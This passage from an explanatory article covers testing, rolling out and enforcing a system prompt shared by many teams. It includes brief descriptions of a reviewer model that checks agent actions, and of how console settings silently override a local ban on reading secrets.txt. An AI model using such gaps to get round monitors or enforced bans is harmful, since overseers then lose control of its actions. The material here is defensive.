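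The two columns of results in this example have a correlation of about 0.5, so by the formula in Kotawala's *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the company needs about 1,470 tasks, half as many as before. At a correlation of 0.8, it would need about 590. In 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that using the same tasks for both sides reduced the number needed by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns of an easy mistake with three of the five formulas and tools the paper compares, which count the variation in only one version's results. Here they give about 1,470 tasks for separate sets instead of 2,940, and a user who then multiplies that figure by one minus the correlation gets about 735, half the right answer.

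Repeating each task also makes it easier to detect a difference between two versions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation due to which tasks are in the test from the variation in a model's answers to the same task. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the first, and averaging several runs reduces the second. On a test of 164 programming problems, the gap needed for statistical significance in a typical comparison was 11 percentage points with neither method, 8 points with the same tasks, and 2 to 4 points with both.

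Repeated runs use more computing time but don't require new tasks. That matters because, as Wu told Willison, customers take a long time to build good evaluations.

A company that rewords one question ten times and counts the versions as ten tasks can overestimate the precision of its results, because the answers will tend to be right or wrong together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors reported for typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the reported error is half its true size, a prompt edit that has no effect will appear to have one about a third of the time.

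*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends calculating what a test could detect before running it. With 100 tasks run once on both versions, the chance of detecting a 3-point drop is only about 11%, so finding no difference would provide little reassurance.

Individual results are useful even when the total is inconclusive. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) counts gains and losses separately for each revision of a prompt. In the example, the net loss of 30 came from 100 new failures and 70 new successes. The prompt's owner can read the 100 failures and see whether most come from one team.

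### Testing one edit for thirty teams

tianpan.co's *The Shared-Prompt Flag Day* describes a security team that needs to change one sentence in a prompt used by 30 teams. Within a day, other teams complain that their output format has broken or their assistant's tone has changed. They want the edit reversed, while the security team needs it to stay. The article names no company and gives no records, so the story is an argument about what could happen. Its main point is that a team can come to depend on behavior the prompt's author never intended, such as a particular phrasing of refusals that the team's software looks for. Tursio had a similar problem when a new model added messages that its software couldn't interpret.

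The article proposes that each team contribute five or ten test cases to a common suite, which the owner runs before every edit. It estimates that 100 cases from each of 30 teams would cost $150 a run, at five cents a case. With 3,000 cases in total, that suite would almost certainly detect a 3-point drop that affected every team. Giving each team an 80% chance of detecting such a drop in its own work would take about 44,000 cases in total. Many companies could afford the roughly $4,400 needed to run them on both versions of the prompt, but few would write that many cases. A handful of cases per team is still enough to reveal a broken format, because it fails nearly every time.

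In the proposal, an edit that fails one team's test cases waits until that team agrees to it. This gives every team a veto, and some vetoes will be mistakes. If each team's test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless edit, at least one of the 30 teams' tests will block the edit 79% of the time. Rerunning the failed cases before blocking the edit would remove most of these false alarms.

Version numbers can't replace the tests. tianpan.co's *The Shared Prompt Service Problem* recommends numbering prompts like software versions, where a small change in the number means that nothing important has changed. The other article on the same site calls such numbers "theater", and it has the better argument, because only a test can show whether an edit labeled minor is minor for the invoicing team.

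Running only the relevant tests would save money. *CASPER* (2026) sorts test cases into groups of related tasks and gives priority to the groups that a change is likely to affect. But the effects of a change are hard to predict. Anthropic, for example, didn't expect its length limit to harm programming.

Tests are also useful when nobody has edited the prompt. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed suite whenever the model, the prompt or the main documents change. Tests run on that schedule would miss a vendor's unannounced update, so *PRISM* (2026) reruns all its tests every day to find model drift within 24 hours. Badagi and colleagues argue that a company with several AI systems should build its testing tools once and share them. That saves work, but a gap in the shared tests would expose every team to the same undetected fault.

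### Releasing slowly and reversing quickly

Anthropic's employees use new Claude Code features before customers do. According to *How to Check and Update Your Claude Code Version*, customers on the "latest" channel get them next, followed by those on "stable", which runs about a week behind and skips releases with major regressions.

A delay protects people only from faults that somebody finds before it ends. In April, a customer who received updates one week late would have avoided the length limit, which lasted four days. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning lasted 15 days, so this customer would probably have received both the bug and its fix a week late.

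A company can release its own instructions in stages if the product allows different text for different groups. The text box in Claude's chat apps doesn't allow this, but administrators of Claude Code can install different files on different groups' machines. Anthropic advises checking a new policy on one machine before sending it to the rest. The first group should include people from each kind of team and users of each model, because a test by programmers alone wouldn't show, for example, that an edit breaks invoices.

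Anthropic updates Claude Code's settings hourly, so it can release a correction as quickly as it released the mistake. But this helps only after someone has noticed the mistake.

The company also has to restore a prompt and model that work together. If it changed both and then restores only the old model, that model will run with a prompt written for the new one. tianpan.co points out that this pair may be untested. An owner can avoid the problem by recording which prompt passed its tests on which model, and restoring both.

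### The pinning dilemma

Besides pinning a prompt or a model, companies can pin the version of Claude Code. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) describes settings for the oldest and newest versions that employees may run. Anthropic removed the length limit by releasing a new version, so staying on an older version can also delay changes to the vendor's prompt.

A team that pins its system prompt to an old version misses good edits as well as bad ones. Suppose 30 teams receive every edit immediately, and the company needs four days to find and withdraw a bad one. Each bad edit then causes 120 team-days of exposure. If every team instead keeps its old version for 90 days, they all avoid the bad edit, but an urgent safety fix also arrives 90 days late, leaving them without it for a total of 2,700 team-days. If a day of either exposure is equally harmful, the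 90-day pin reduces total harm only when bad edits are more than 22.5 times as common as urgent fixes.

A seven-day delay also avoids the bad edit, but it leaves 30 teams without each urgent fix for a week, or 210 team-days in total. The delay is worthwhile when bad edits are nearly twice as common as urgent fixes, which seems much more likely. It works only if some people use the new version during that week, because otherwise nobody finds the fault.

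In the scenario from tianpan.co, teams stay pinned to old prompt versions for so long that the company maintains four versions, three with known compliance gaps. The article suggests withdrawing each version 90 days after its successor appears. A 90-day wait is reasonable for a change of tone but far too long for a sentence that stops an assistant from revealing customers' account details.

One solution is to let teams delay ordinary edits but send urgent ones to everyone. The urgent route needs strict limits, because someone could also send a hasty edit through it, just as CrowdStrike's bad rule file reached customers who had chosen to delay updates. Another solution is to add the urgent sentence to every version of the prompt still in use, but the owner would then have to test each version with each model. Four versions and four models would make 16 combinations. If software can check the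 rule, enforcing it through a setting avoids both problems.

### A short core and local additions

A shorter shared prompt has fewer instructions that could cause failures across the company. A company can limit the shared prompt to rules that every team needs and have each team add its own formats and procedures. A mistake in the invoicing team's additions then affects only invoices.

Wu's advice to Willison suggests deciding whether an instruction belongs in the core by how often it would be wrong. A model receives the system prompt with every request, so an instruction that is right 90% of the time still applies in the 10% of cases where it is wrong. Claude Code's prompt used to require Claude to verify every change to what users see, even when someone wanted a quick fix to one line of text. If a company applied an instruction that is right 90% of the time to all of its 20,000 sessions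 a day, the instruction would be wrong in about 2,000 of them.

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that its newest models need much less instruction, and that removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt caused no measurable loss on coding evaluations. One deleted instruction was to write no comments in code by default. Its replacement is to match the surrounding code, which suits projects with many comments as well as those with few. In guidance that Willison quotes, OpenAI reports improvements of roughly 10 to 15% on a sample of its own coding evaluations after shortening prompts.

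Anthropic doesn't say how small a loss it could have measured. A test with the same correlation as before would need about 12,800 tasks to detect a drop from 80% to 79%. Anthropic kept the full prompt for its older models, so a company whose teams use both old and new models can't assume that one short prompt will suit every model.

Local additions can also undermine the standard. Suppose the shared prompt requires formal English, and a sales team adds "Sound like a friend" because customers dislike the formal replies. If the team doesn't tell the prompt's owner, the owner will keep testing a version the team no longer uses. The added line may also conflict with a later edit that works well for everyone else. If each of 30 teams has a 10% chance per quarter of adding such a line, and nobody removes any, about 13 teams will still use the standard prompt unchanged after two years.

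These lines accumulate because people add them when something goes wrong and rarely have a reason to delete them. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Code now audits your instructions for old prompting habits*, found 9,715 words in the three instruction files that load with every session on one of his projects. Most of the text had been added in response to past mistakes, and many rules still included the date of the mistake. He had begun deleting the history and keeping the rules. This shortens what the model reads, but someone should keep the reason for each rule elsewhere so that a later owner can tell whether the rule is still needed.

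A company can allow exceptions to the shared prompt and keep track of them by requiring each one to have an owner, a reason and an expiry date. The shared prompt's owner can then include the exceptions in the tests. If several teams have made the same exception, the shared rule is probably wrong.

### When an enforced setting fails

Enforced settings still apply when the model ignores an instruction, but they also come from shared files. Suppose a security team installs a settings file on every laptop that stops Claude Code from reading secrets.txt. Later, a colleague uses Anthropic's web console to set a default model for the whole company. Anthropic says that console settings rank above files on the laptop. It also says that, by default, Claude Code takes its policy from the highest-ranked source and ignores most settings in the others. Once Claude Code receives the console settings, it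 stops enforcing the ban on secrets.txt.

Neither source contains a mistake, and Claude Code shows no warning. An employee can discover the problem by running "/status", which lists the sources that Claude Code skipped. Administrators can instead keep the ban by combining the sources, but this also combines their lists of permitted actions, so it is safe only when administrators control every source.

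Claude Code won't start if a settings file isn't valid JSON, even when another source supplies a valid policy. One missing bracket in a file sent to 2,000 laptops would therefore stop Claude Code on all of them. Engineers call this failing closed, and for a rule that protects passwords it is usually better than running without the rule. Limits on software versions fail open instead, so Claude Code ignores a limit it can't read and starts anyway.

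PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* describes a setting companies can use to make Claude Code exit if it can't fetch the current policy from the server. This prevents anyone from starting a session under outdated rules, but a network failure then stops everyone who tries to start one.

Claude Code's settings from the web console also apply only in Claude Code. Claude Cowork, the agent for office work, never fetches them, and they don't cover developers who reach the model through another tool. A company that relies on one central ban may therefore have teams that never receive it.

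Some enforcement now also depends on prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks each action before the software allows it, and administrators can specify for that model which systems the company trusts. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a written policy for the reviewer in Codex, and a company's version of that policy takes precedence over an employee's. A careless sentence in the administrators' instructions or the reviewer policy could allow the same harmful action for every team, so both need the same owners and tests as the shared prompt.

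### Different prompts for teams that check one another

A shared prompt is most dangerous when one team's job is to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the prompt says "Reject any refund request with incomplete paperwork", but the company's actual policy allows exceptions. The refunds team's assistant could then reject a valid request, and if the auditors' assistant has the same instruction, it would probably approve the rejection.

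The auditors' assistant should therefore work from the refund policy itself, under a prompt that someone else wrote. That prompt should also set a different task, such as looking for customers whom the company wrongly refused. Experiments with specialized proof-checking prompts support changing the task more than rewording the same instructions. Using a different model would probably help too.

The company would have to maintain a second prompt and settle more disagreements, some of them caused by the auditors' own errors. A second prompt isn't worth the trouble for most pairs of teams, but it makes more sense for payments, security and other work where the check is the last chance to stop a mistake.
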